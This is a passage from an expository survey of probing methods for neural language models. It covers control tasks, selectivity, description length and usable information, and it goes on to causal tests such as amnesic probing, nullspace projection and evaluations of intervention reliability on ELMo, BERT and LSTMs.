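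In the untrained LSTM, the part-of-speech probe scored 93.7% on the first layer and 90.5% on the second. The first layer also scored higher in most of the trained networks, so Zhang and Bowman suggested that its advantage comes from the LSTM's design rather than the training task.

### Control tasks

Zhang and Bowman inferred that their probes memorised words. Hewitt and Liang devised a way to measure this. A control task has the same inputs and the same set of possible labels as the real task, but its labels are arbitrary. For part of speech, they drew one of the 45 tags at random for each word type, meaning each distinct word in the vocabulary, and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word. If $C(v)$ is the tag drawn for word $v$, the labels for a sentence are

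$$f_{\text{control}}(x_1,\ldots,x_T) = \big(C(x_1),\ldots,C(x_T)\big).$$

They drew each tag with probability equal to its frequency in real text, so that the two tasks had a similar mix of labels.

*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), which applies the method to part-of-speech tagging, illustrates the worry with the word "walk". A probe could learn that this word's vector goes with "verb" without detecting the word's role in the sentence. An invented control task with four tags might look like this:

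| | They | walk | the | dog | The | walk | ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tag | pronoun | verb | determiner | noun | determiner | noun | verb |
| Control tag | verb | determiner | noun | noun | noun | determiner | pronoun |

The real tag of "walk" changes with the sentence, but its control tag stays the same. No grammatical rule predicts the control tags, so a probe has to identify each word and memorize its tag. If every occurrence had a fresh random tag instead, no probe could beat chance on new sentences.

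Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

Suppose a test set has 1,000 words, 40 of which never occurred in the training sentences. One probe gets 950 real tags and 700 control tags right, so its selectivity is 25 points. Another gets 960 and 930 right, so its selectivity is 3 points. No probe can learn the control tags of the 40 new words, so the highest possible control score is 960 plus a few lucky guesses. The second probe has memorised almost all the control tags it could, and it may have got its ten extra real tags right by memorising too.

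### Selectivity of linear and MLP probes

Hewitt and Liang's own results look much like this example. They probed the first LSTM layer of ELMo:

| Part-of-speech probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, two hidden layers of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear, weight matrix limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
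| MLP, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger MLPs gain 0.1 points on the real task and more than 20 on the random one. Even the linear probe correctly predicts arbitrary tags for 71% of words. Cutting the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely lowers its score on the real task, so most of its capacity was unnecessary for that task.

For dependencies, the probe had to pick each word's head from all the words in the sentence. The control task gave each word type one of three random rules, under which its head was always the word itself, the first word of the sentence or the last. A bilinear probe, which scores a pair of words by weighted products of their entries, reached 89.0% on real heads and 82.4% on random ones. The MLP with one hidden layer reached 92.3% and 93.0%, so it learned the arbitrary rules slightly better than the grammar. (The paper's text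 credits the default bilinear probe with a selectivity of 16.7, but its table gives 6.6. The higher figure belongs to a probe trained with dropout.)

Dropout, which switches off random entries during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, but it did little to improve the selectivity of MLPs on part of speech. Smaller hidden layers, fewer training sentences and a penalty on large weights all improved selectivity, but only at some settings. Hewitt and Liang did not conclude that researchers should always use linear probes. After tuning, the MLP with two hidden layers still found more real heads than the bilinear probe (92.8% against 91.0%), so a bilinear probe may be unable to extract some of the syntactic information in ELMo.

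Hewitt and Liang also compared the mistakes made by linear and MLP probes. In names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the MLP often tagged "Systems" as a plural proper noun, although the correct tag was singular. The linear probe made this mistake much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspected that the MLP detected separate signs that the word was plural and that it was part of a name, then combined them itself. If so, the plural proper noun tag came partly from the probe rather than the network.

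### Selectivity and layers

The same method gave a surprising result for ELMo's two LSTM layers. The control scores below are calculated from the accuracies and selectivities Hewitt and Liang reported.

| What the probe reads | Linear: real | Linear: control | Linear: selectivity | MLP: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 4.5 |
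| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 8.8 |

Earlier papers had found that layer 1 was better than layer 2 for part of speech. Its accuracy is 0.6 points higher, but layer 2's selectivity is 5.4 points higher. Hewitt and Liang suggested that probes on layer 1 rely more on the identity of the word, which is easier to read there. Layer 2 barely beats the untrained network on accuracy, but this doesn't necessarily mean that training contributed nothing, because the probe on layer 2 gets much less help from word identity than the probe on the untrained network.

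Layer 2's higher selectivity comes entirely from its lower control accuracy, so it does not show that layer 2 represents part of speech better. A layer that made words harder to identify would gain selectivity in the same way, even if it represented grammar no better. The pattern is also less consistent than claimed in the paper's text, since the bilinear dependency probe was slightly more selective on layer 1 (6.7, against 6.2 on layer 2).

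*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that random labels isolate the probe's contribution. It replaces the separate classifier with a prompt to the language model, and tests in the paper suggested that this method had little ability to learn the task by itself. Yet the method scored 74.48% on a part-of-speech control task, only 19.80 points below its score on real tags, which would make it the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity. Although the control tags are random, the activations still provide the word identities that a probe needs to look them up.

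A control task also needs to assign its random labels to something that recurs, such as word types. Whole sentences rarely appear twice, so a random label for each sentence would be impossible to predict on new data. Researchers have to choose which shortcut to rule out. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether patching a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run will recover the answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore gives every position a fixed random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Against the shuffled labels, all 50 probes in the main experiments had positive selectivity, averaging 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5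 7B. These are differences in AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random successful state above a random failed one.

### The argument for the strongest probe

Pimentel and colleagues disputed the idea that researchers should stop a probe from learning the task. They took the aim of probing to be an estimate of the mutual information between the activations $R$ and the property $T$. For any probe $q$, the cross-entropy splits into two parts:

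$$H_q(T \mid R) = H(T \mid R) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid r)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid r)\big)\big].$$

The first part is the uncertainty that would remain even with a perfect probe of the activations. The second measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is never negative. Restricting the probe leaves the first part unchanged and can only increase the second, so it makes the estimate of the information worse. A probe that learns the task reduces the second part, as an accurate estimate requires.

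The first section showed that a network's activations, whether it is trained or untrained, almost certainly hold as much information about part of speech as the sentence does. As probes improve, their estimates for every network should therefore approach the same number, which describes how well English text determines parts of speech. Pimentel and colleagues drew this conclusion themselves and wrote that it casts doubt on whether probing makes sense as a scientific endeavour.

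Their alternative to a control task is a control function $c$, which deliberately discards part of the activation. In their experiments it kept only the identity of the word. The gain is the extra information in the full activation:

$$\mathcal{G} = I(T;R) - I(T;c(R)) = H(T \mid c(R)) - H(T \mid R).$$

Suppose a tenth of the words in a text are nouns half the time and verbs the other half, and each remaining word always has the same tag. Knowing the word leaves an average of 0.1 bits of uncertainty about its tag. If the full activation resolves every ambiguous case, the gain is 0.1 bits, however good the network is. Pimentel and colleagues said that the gain measures how much a task depends on context, and that we learn little about representations from it.

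An experimenter who still prefers a simple probe needs a different reason for restricting it. The usual reason is to test how easily information can be extracted from the network, and other researchers proposed ways to measure this.

### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. In its setup, Alice has the activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label a probability of $p$, an ideal code uses $-\log_2 p$ bits for it, so better predictions shorten the message. Bob also needs the probe to decode the labels, so the message length must account for the probe too.

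In the online code, Alice never sends the probe's weights. She and Bob agree in advance on the type of probe, its starting weights and its training procedure. She sends the first $t_1$ labels at a fixed cost of $\log_2 K$ bits each, where $K$ is the number of classes. Both then train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses it to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat this until Bob has all the labels. The total length is

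$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big),$$

where $\theta_i$ stands for the probe's weights after training on the first $t_i$ labels, and $t_S$ is the size of the whole dataset.

Suppose Alice sends 16 words, each either a noun or a verb, in blocks that end at words 2, 4, 8 and 16. The table compares two invented networks and gives, in brackets, the probability the probe assigns to each correct label.

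| Words | Bits with network A | Bits with network B |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 2.00 (no probe yet) | 2.00 (no probe yet) |
| 3–4 | 0.64 (0.80) | 2.00 (0.50) |
| 5–8 | 0.30 (0.95) | 2.06 (0.70) |
| 9–16 | 0.59 (0.95) | 0.59 (0.95) |
| Total | 3.53 | 6.65 |

By the last block both probes predict equally well, so a final accuracy score would not distinguish the networks. The labels for network B still took almost twice as many bits to encode because its probe needed more examples.

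Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment on ELMo with a large MLP that had two hidden layers. Lengths are in kilobits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy: real | Accuracy: control | Length: real | Length: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On the word vectors, the probe scores higher on random tags than on real ones. This makes sense because the word alone determines its random tag, while some real tags depend on context. Yet the random tags take far more bits to send, since the probe has to learn them word by word. On layer 1, the two accuracies differ by less than six points, but the random tags take more than five times as many bits. The real tags take about 0.1 bits each, compared with 5.5 bits for a code that treats all 45 tags as equally likely.

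These results also help answer the question that selectivity left open. Real tags have a shorter description from layer 1 than from layer 2, so part of speech is easier to read from layer 1. The lower accuracy on layer 2 therefore reflects a real but small difference, and layer 2's selectivity is high because word identities are hard to read there.

Voita and Titov also tried a variational code, in which Alice does send the probe's weights, using fewer bits for those that need less precision. For layer 1, this code took 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the random ones, and it ranked the layers in the same order as the online code. This agreement links two earlier remedies. Zhang and Bowman had reduced the probe's training data, which the online code accounts for, and Hewitt and Liang had reduced the probe's size, which the variational code accounts for. Reducing either one favours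 activations with a strong, simple relation to the labels. Description lengths also stayed stable across ten probe designs, so researchers did not have to search for a suitable one.

The measure is still somewhat arbitrary. When Alice and Bob have more labels, the early mistakes are averaged over more examples, and the average length per label approaches the trained probe's cross-entropy. With a very flexible probe and unlimited labels, the measure would therefore lead to the same conclusion as Pimentel and colleagues' argument. A description length is informative only if the dataset size and the way the probe was trained are stated.

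### Information for a limited reader

Xu and colleagues proposed another definition in 2020, usually called V-information or usable information. They fix a family $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes, and define $H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R)$ as the lowest cross-entropy that any member of the family can reach. The usable information is then

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to T) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R),$$

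where $H_{\mathcal{V}}(T)$ is the lowest cross-entropy without the activations. If the family contains every possible predictor, this equals ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, a network's processing can increase the usable information, just as it can for an agent that learns from limited data. The restriction on the probe is now part of the quantity and no longer a source of error in estimating it.

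Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, took this approach with image networks. They trained decoders to reconstruct small patches of a layer's input from its output and compared trained layers with random ones. Wherever a layer compressed its input, wider nonlinear decoders kept recovering more, so the absolute scores depended on the decoder. But in 18 of 20 cases, switching from the linear decoder to the widest one did not change whether the trained or the random layer scored better. Comparisons between networks can therefore be fairly robust to the choice of decoder.

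A random layer differs from a trained one in many ways at once, so they also copied one property of the trained weights at a time onto random weights. Copying the directions along which the trained weights act tended to make the input easier to recover, while copying the strengths along those directions tended to make it harder. These effects can partly cancel, so a small gap between trained and untrained networks need not mean that training changed little.

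Conditional probing, a further extension of V-information from 2021, changes how we compare activations with a baseline $B$, such as the word vectors. The usual method trains one probe on the baseline and another on the activations and compares their scores. Conditional probing gives the second probe both inputs:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to T \mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid B, R).$$

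Suppose a limited probe can determine half of the uncertain tags in a text from word vectors, and only the other half from the activations. If each tag carries one bit, either input alone leaves an average of 0.5 bits of uncertainty per tag, so the usual comparison shows no difference between them. With both inputs, the probe can determine every tag, so the activations add 0.5 bits per tag to what the word vectors provide.

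In theory, Pimentel and colleagues' gain does not need this correction, because a perfect probe can always work out the word from the activations. A real probe may fail to do so and then do worse on the full activations than on the word vectors. The estimated gain can therefore be negative, although the true gain cannot.

### What the measures imply for the auto-encoder

The auto-encoder that copied sentences but hid their voice from logistic regression shows how these measures differ. About 83% of Shi and colleagues' test sentences were active, so learning the voice of a sentence is worth an average of

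$$-0.828\log_2 0.828 - 0.172\log_2 0.172 \approx 0.66 \text{ bits}.$$

The decoder could reproduce most sentences nearly word for word, so the encoder's states must contain almost all of those 0.66 bits. Pimentel and colleagues' strongest probe would estimate this quantity. A logistic regression appears to be able to use almost none of that information, since it was no more accurate than always answering "active". Accuracy is a rough guide here, because a probe can improve its probabilities without changing any of its answers. The same kind of probe was right 92.8% of the time on the translation encoder.

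Nobody has measured the description length of voice for these two encoders. With logistic regression, the auto-encoder's labels would probably take about 0.66 bits each to send, no matter how many Alice had already sent. An MLP might start to learn the pattern after enough examples, and the description length would then reflect how many it needed.

### Which probes suit the geometry of activations?

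The measures above take a family of probes as given, whereas Lee and Kondor tried to derive one. They started from their result that two models with identical outputs can have final-layer activations that differ by an invertible affine map. Such a map should not prevent a probe from detecting a property that is available in the activations. They also required the possible scoring functions to form a linear space of finite dimension, which limits the probe's capacity. They proved that only polynomials up to some fixed degree meet both conditions. Linear probes, which have degree 1, are the first useful case.

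A degree-2 probe can also use products of pairs of entries. In the example from the first section, with nouns at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ and verbs at $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$, no line separates the classes, but the product $h_1h_2$ is $1$ for every noun and $-1$ for every verb. Products would also let the probe identify passive sentences in the invented encoder, where a sentence is passive if a participle directly follows a form of "be". The probe would multiply the entry for "be" at each position by the entry for a participle at the next position and add up the results.

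For activations of 1,000 numbers and 45 tags, a full polynomial probe of degree 2 has about 22.6 million coefficients, many more than the MLP it might replace. Lee and Kondor therefore used only a few products, each multiplying two weighted sums of the activations. On a task about agreement between two words, a probe with one such product beat linear probes by 16.8 to 20.0 points of AUROC across several sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models.

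The theorem is a weaker argument against MLP probes than it may seem. An MLP can absorb a change of coordinates into its first layer, so MLPs of a given width already satisfy the symmetry condition. They fail the other condition, closure under addition, because the sum of two MLPs generally requires a wider one. The choice between polynomials and MLPs therefore still depends on how one limits capacity.

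### When accuracy stops being informative

In large current models, probes often score so close to 100% that accuracy can't be used to rank anything. *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) showed how early in training this can happen. It used linear probes on OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code, to tell a Python construct from the same word in another role, such as the "for" that starts a loop from a "for" inside a comment, a string or a name. The test examples used different program structures from the training examples, and probes trained on shuffled labels scored 50%.

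The median accuracy over 164 constructs was 0.653 on the untrained network's residual stream. It rose to 0.998 at the first trained checkpoint, after 4.19 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). It was 0.999 both after 84 billion tokens and at the end of pretraining, after about 2 trillion. The lowest score for any construct at a trained checkpoint was 0.902.

The jump from the untrained baseline of 0.653 to 0.998 is good evidence that training made the roles easier to separate. The baseline depends on where the probe reads. In the hidden units of the untrained network's MLPs, the median was 0.802, although no construct reached 0.99 there either. Wilam's measure of individual neurons kept changing over the 2 trillion tokens after the first checkpoint, and removing the neurons it picked out did more damage to the model's predictions later in training. These results indicate that the model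 kept learning about the constructs, even though probe accuracy suggested it had stopped.

Description length might still distinguish checkpoints at which accuracy has levelled off, because probes that reach 99.9% can differ in how many examples they need. Wilam did not report description length, but he did report the probe's margin, which measures how far the examples lie from its boundary. The median margins at the three checkpoints were 13.8, 16.5 and 14.8. The margin varies, but it is only one number per construct and doesn't identify any neurons.

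### Reporting standards

Barez and colleagues recommend six practices for probing research. Researchers should report control-task results, use the simplest probe unless they can justify a more complex one, and show the trend across layers as well as the best score. They should also repeat experiments with different random seeds and data splits. The other two practices concern the difference between encoding a property and using it, which researchers need interventions to test.

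The advice to prefer simple probes follows Hewitt and Liang more than Pimentel and colleagues. It is sound for finding out what a layer makes easy to read, but a simple probe is the wrong tool for estimating how much information the layer holds. Barez and colleagues also describe a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs. Taken literally, this means giving each example its own random label. Every probe would then score near chance on the control task and look more selective than it is.

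Repetition matters for the baseline as well as for the probe. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, tested whether linear probes can reveal that a language model saw a benchmark's questions during training. The probes could also exploit superficial differences between the benchmark and the comparison questions, so he subtracted a baseline to account for these. When he re-estimated that baseline with different random splits of the data, it varied 1.30 to 1.56 times as much as the chance results he tested the probe against. Including the baseline's uncertainty raised the $p$-value of his one apparently significant result from 0.0075 to 0.0745. Selectivity is also a difference between two estimates, so a gap of a point or two from a single run means little.

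### Why a failed probe is weak evidence of absence

Barez and colleagues say it is inappropriate to infer from a probe's low accuracy that the activations lack the information. In Pimentel and colleagues' argument, a probe's performance sets only a lower bound on how much information the activations hold, so they may hold more than a bad probe finds.

A probe can fail for several reasons. The network may encode the property nonlinearly, as the auto-encoder apparently did with voice, or the labels may define the property differently from how the network represents it, as happened with linear probes of a model trained on the board game Othello. The information may be at another layer or another word, like the structure that a left-to-right encoder cannot identify until it reads "said". The probe may also have too little training data, as when Zhang and Bowman trained one on the untrained LSTM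 with only 400 sentences.

Braun could check his probes against a known case, because the developers of some of his models had deliberately put the benchmark questions into the training data. The probes still found no significant difference. Either the models kept no trace of the questions that a linear probe could read at the chosen points, or the test was too noisy to detect one, and Braun did not determine which.

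A negative result is more convincing when the same probe succeeds elsewhere with the same labels and the same amount of data. Logistic regression detected voice in Shi and colleagues' translation encoder, so its failure on their auto-encoder cannot be due to bad labels or a faulty training procedure.

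## Does the network use the information that a probe finds?

A translation encoder may keep a sentence's tense because the decoder uses it, or only because nothing in training removed it. A probe could score equally well either way. To tell the two cases apart, researchers have trained networks on tasks for which a property is useless, and have changed the activations of trained networks to see whether the output changes.

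### Information the task does not need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) used natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. From the 392,702 training pairs in the MultiNLI dataset, they kept only the 69,652 whose main verbs were both in the past tense. Since tense is the same in every pair, it cannot help a network choose between the three answers. They built two similar sets, one with only singular subjects and one with only singular objects. They trained networks on each set and, for comparison, trained the same networks on random MultiNLI samples of equal size, in which the tense or number varies.

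An MLP probe then predicted each property from the sentence vectors. The words that carried the property in the probe's test sentences did not appear in its training sentences, so the probe could not succeed by memorising them. The table gives accuracy in per cent for a bidirectional LSTM that averages its hidden states into one vector. Guessing would score 50%.

| Property | Same in all training pairs | Varies in training |
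|---|---|---|
| Tense of main verb | 82.8 | 82.9 |
| Number of subject | 78.8 | 79.5 |
| Number of object | 75.5 | 76.1 |

Across four kinds of sentence encoder, the two scores never differed by more than 2.7 points. Much of the information came from the networks' pretrained word vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, the LSTM's tense score fell to 63.1% with constant tense and 63.8% with varying tense. Its scores on the subject's number fell less, to 69.1% and 68.5%.

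Constant tense is an imperfect control. The rules that sorted the sentences agreed with the probing dataset's tense labels only 89% of the time, so some present-tense verbs probably remained. Also, when tense rarely varies, training does little to make the network discard it. A second experiment with artificial strings avoids both problems. The task was to determine whether two strings of the letters *a* and *b* began with the same letter, and the experimenters inserted a *c* into a random half of the strings. The *c* was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe still detected it well above chance. Shrinking the network's vectors made the *c* harder to detect without hurting performance on the task, so networks with spare capacity may keep more irrelevant information.

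These results show that a property can be decodable even if training never rewarded the network for representing it, but they don't rule out that the finished network uses the property. For example, a network trained only on past-tense sentences might still respond to tense when it receives a present-tense one.

A network can also contain information that a task needs and still get the answer wrong. *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018) trained a bidirectional LSTM to recover the suffixes of Basque words. Even when the network predicted the wrong suffix, probes could recover much of the information needed for the right one.

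### Correcting a network through its probe

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, used probes to change how an LSTM language model handles number agreement. In "the key to the cabinets is missing", the verb must agree with "key", although "cabinets" is closer. The model passes an item if it gives the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one.

Probes that predicted the verb's number from the upper layer's hidden state averaged 90% accuracy on sentences the model got right and 62% on those it got wrong. Giulianelli and colleagues also trained a separate probe for each position between subject and verb. A probe trained at the subject worked poorly a few words later, while probes trained at the positions in between worked fairly well on each other's data. The network therefore seems to store the number differently at the subject than at later words.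 In the sentences it got wrong, the signal was weaker at the subject, before any misleading noun appeared.

They therefore intervened just after the subject. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the probe's error on the correct number $z$, they moved the activations a small step in the direction that reduces it:

$$h' = h - \eta\, \nabla_h\, \mathcal{L}\big(g(h), z\big), \qquad \eta = 0.5.$$

For a logistic-regression probe that gives label 1 the probability $p$, this becomes

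$$h' = h + \eta\,(z - p)\,w.$$

The activation moves along the probe's weight vector, and it moves further when the probe's error is larger. The LSTM then processes the rest of the sentence as usual.

The intervention raised the model's accuracy from 78.1% to 85.4% on natural sentences, and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense versions with the same grammar. The first gain is only three of 41 sentences. The second is about 18 of 369 and is better evidence, although the nonsense sentences are not independent, since each group of nine is built on the same original. In "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", the unchanged model gave "suggest" a slightly higher probability than "suggests". With the intervention, "suggests" became clearly more probable.

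A gain in accuracy is more informative than a loss would be. Many changes to a network's activations make it less accurate, but a change that makes the verb agree more often must affect something the network uses for agreement. The experimenters had to supply the correct answer, so the method can test the representation but cannot correct a model's errors on new sentences without that answer.

### Erasing a property

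Erasure tests use from the other side, by removing the information and checking whether performance suffers. A linear probe for a property with two values reads the activation only along its weight vector $w$. Subtracting the activation's component in that direction leaves the probe with nothing to read:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w.$$

In the invented noun–verb example from the first section, $w = (2,-2)$, so $\lVert w \rVert^2 = 8$. The activation for "child" was $(2.0, 0.5)$, and $h^\top w = 3$. Erasure gives

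$$\tilde{h} = (2.0, 0.5) - \tfrac{3}{8}\,(2,-2) = (1.25, 1.25).$$

For "eat", at $(0.5, 2.0)$, $h^\top w = -3$, and the result is also $(1.25, 1.25)$. The probe now gives both words a 50% chance of being a noun.

Whether erasure changes the network's output depends on the next layer. If that layer computes only the sum $h_1 + h_2$, as in the first section, the output stays the same because both sums are still 2.5. If it uses only $h_1$, its input changes from 2.0 to 1.25 for "child" and from 0.5 to 1.25 for "eat", so the network can no longer treat the two words differently.

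In real activations, one projection is seldom enough, because several directions can each carry part of the same information. *Null It Out* (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which repeats the step. The experimenter trains a linear classifier, projects out the directions it uses, trains another classifier on what remains, and continues until no new classifier does clearly better than always giving the most common label. The complete erasure is the product of all the projections,

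$$P = P_m P_{m-1} \cdots P_1 P_0.$$

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used INLP to find out which properties BERT needs to predict words. They erased one property at a time from the last layer of BERT-base and passed the altered activations to the part of the model that chooses a word.

Erasing hundreds of directions may hurt performance regardless of what information they contain. Elazar and colleagues therefore removed the same number of random directions as a control. The table covers the setting in which BERT's input includes the word it has to predict. Without any erasure, BERT predicts the word correctly about 94% of the time. The last two columns give its accuracy, in per cent, after each kind of removal.

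| Property | Majority class | Linear probe | Directions removed (of 768) | Property erased | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency type | 11.4 | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 13.2 | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named-entity type | 86.1 | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
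| End of phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe can identify the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, but erasing that information does not harm word prediction. Erasing the twelve parts of speech lowers word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, while erasing random directions lowers it by about 4. The result for dependency types is much harder to interpret because the procedure removed all but 30 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing random ones was almost as harmful. Elazar and colleagues concluded that dependency information is important for word prediction, but this comparison gives little support for that claim.

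BERT was trained mainly to predict masked words, so a second version of the experiment masked the target word. BERT predicted the word with 57.0% accuracy without erasure, 33.3% after erasing information about the twelve parts of speech, and 54.6% after removing random directions. For dependency types, accuracy was 4.7% after either erasure or random removal, because the procedure had removed all the information in the representation.

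The kinds of error are more informative than the overall drop in accuracy. Erasing part of speech lowered accuracy on masked conjunctions from 78.0% to 4.3% and on determiners from 82.3% to 16.6%, but on nouns only from 42.9% to 34.3%. Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, BERT predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the erasure and 3,982 times after it. In one sentence, it replaced "and" with "rotate". We would expect these mistakes if BERT uses part of speech to decide what kind of word fits a gap.

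Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage caused by erasure ($p = 0.871$). Six cases are too few to rule out a moderate relation, and the procedure removed different numbers of directions for different properties. The phrase boundaries are better evidence that a high probe score does not imply use, since one property that is easy to decode and harmless to erase is enough to show this.

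Even this result concerns only the last layer. When Elazar and colleagues erased phrase boundaries at earlier layers and then ran the remaining layers, masked-word prediction worsened most around layers 5 to 7, though the effect was small. BERT may use phrase boundaries in its middle layers but not in its last. When the word was left visible, erasing part of speech hurt prediction most at layer 11, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that BERT processes parts of speech first.

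### What erasure leaves open

A network may use a property even if erasing it leaves the output unchanged, because the network may hold another copy. Barez and colleagues warn of both redundant representations and alternative routes through the network. Elazar and colleagues saw signs of both. When they erased the twelve parts of speech at any of the first seven layers, with the word visible, probes on later layers came within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy. Those layers could have rebuilt the information from nonlinear traces, which INLP does not remove, or from BERT's special marker positions, which the erasure did not touch.

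A drop in accuracy is also ambiguous, because the classifiers in INLP use whatever helps them predict the labels, including properties correlated with the target. For example, a word's position in the sentence is correlated with its grammatical role. Elazar and colleagues checked for this by giving the true labels back to the model as extra input and retraining only its output layer. With the target word visible, accuracy returned to within two points of its original level, or rose above it, for every property except dependency types, where it reached only 73.8%. Recovery shows that the missing labels are enough to make up for the damage, but the erasure may still have removed other information.

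Newer erasure methods remove less than INLP. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) replaced INLP's many rounds with a single projection along the difference between the average activations of the two classes. In experiments on gender in word vectors, this blocked linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the similarities between other words less. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeated amnesic probing with this method and with LEACE, another linear erasure method. In two of three cases, removing random directions lowered the model's performance more than INLP's erasure did. Under Elazar and colleagues' rule, such a result is not evidence that the model uses the property. Neither newer method had this problem, so some conclusions drawn from INLP may depend more on the erasure method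 than on the network.

Erasure can also create activations that the network never produces. In the invented example, "child" and "eat" both ended up exactly on the boundary between nouns and verbs, where no training word lies. The later layers have never had to process such an input, and their reaction to it may reveal little about how they normally work. A different intervention reverses the component along $w$ where erasure removes it:

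$$h' = h - 2\,\frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w = (2.0, 0.5) - \tfrac{6}{8}\,(2,-2) = (0.5, 2.0).$$

This turns the activation of "child" into that of "eat", an activation the network does produce. Real activations will rarely match this neatly, but the example shows why changing a property to another value can be a fairer test than deleting it.

### How reliable are the interventions?

In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) tried to measure whether an intervention does what the experimenter intends. They used BERT and sentences such as "The boy with the keys [blank] the door", in which the model chooses between "locks" and "lock". The interventions targeted the grammatical number of the subject, "boy", and were supposed to leave that of the nearby noun, "keys", unchanged.

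Canby and colleagues trained validation probes for both properties, on different data from the probes that guided the interventions. They then compared the validation probes' outputs before and after each change. *Completeness* measures how close the output for the target property comes to the intended one. That is certainty about the new value if the intervention swaps values, or an even split if it erases the property. Their *selectivity* measures how little the output for the other property changes, and is unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's measure of the same name. Both run from 0 to 1, and reliability is their harmonic mean:

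$$\text{reliability} = \frac{2 \times \text{completeness} \times \text{selectivity}}{\text{completeness} + \text{selectivity}}.$$

Suppose an intervention is meant to turn a singular subject into a plural one, and afterwards the validation probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.9. Completeness is then 0.9. If the probability that the nearby noun is plural falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the change is 0.2 out of a possible 0.8, so selectivity is 0.75. Reliability is about 0.82.

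The table shows their results for BERT's last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting. AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP but changes the activation so that they predict the other value. FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack change the activation using the gradient of an MLP probe, much as Giulianelli and colleagues used the gradient of their own probe.

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
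|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | swaps the value, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | swaps the value, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | swaps the value, nonlinear | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | swaps the value, nonlinear | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | erases, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | erases, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

No method was reliable at every layer. The nonlinear methods did best at layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep at layers 10 to 12, while the two erasure methods were the least reliable at nearly every layer. Canby and colleagues attribute erasure's low scores to its aim of removing number information altogether. The activation for "boys" is an example of what making "boy" plural should produce, but no English sentence has a subject without number, so there is no such example for erasing number. The validation probes were not trained on activations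 without number either, which may explain part of erasure's low score.

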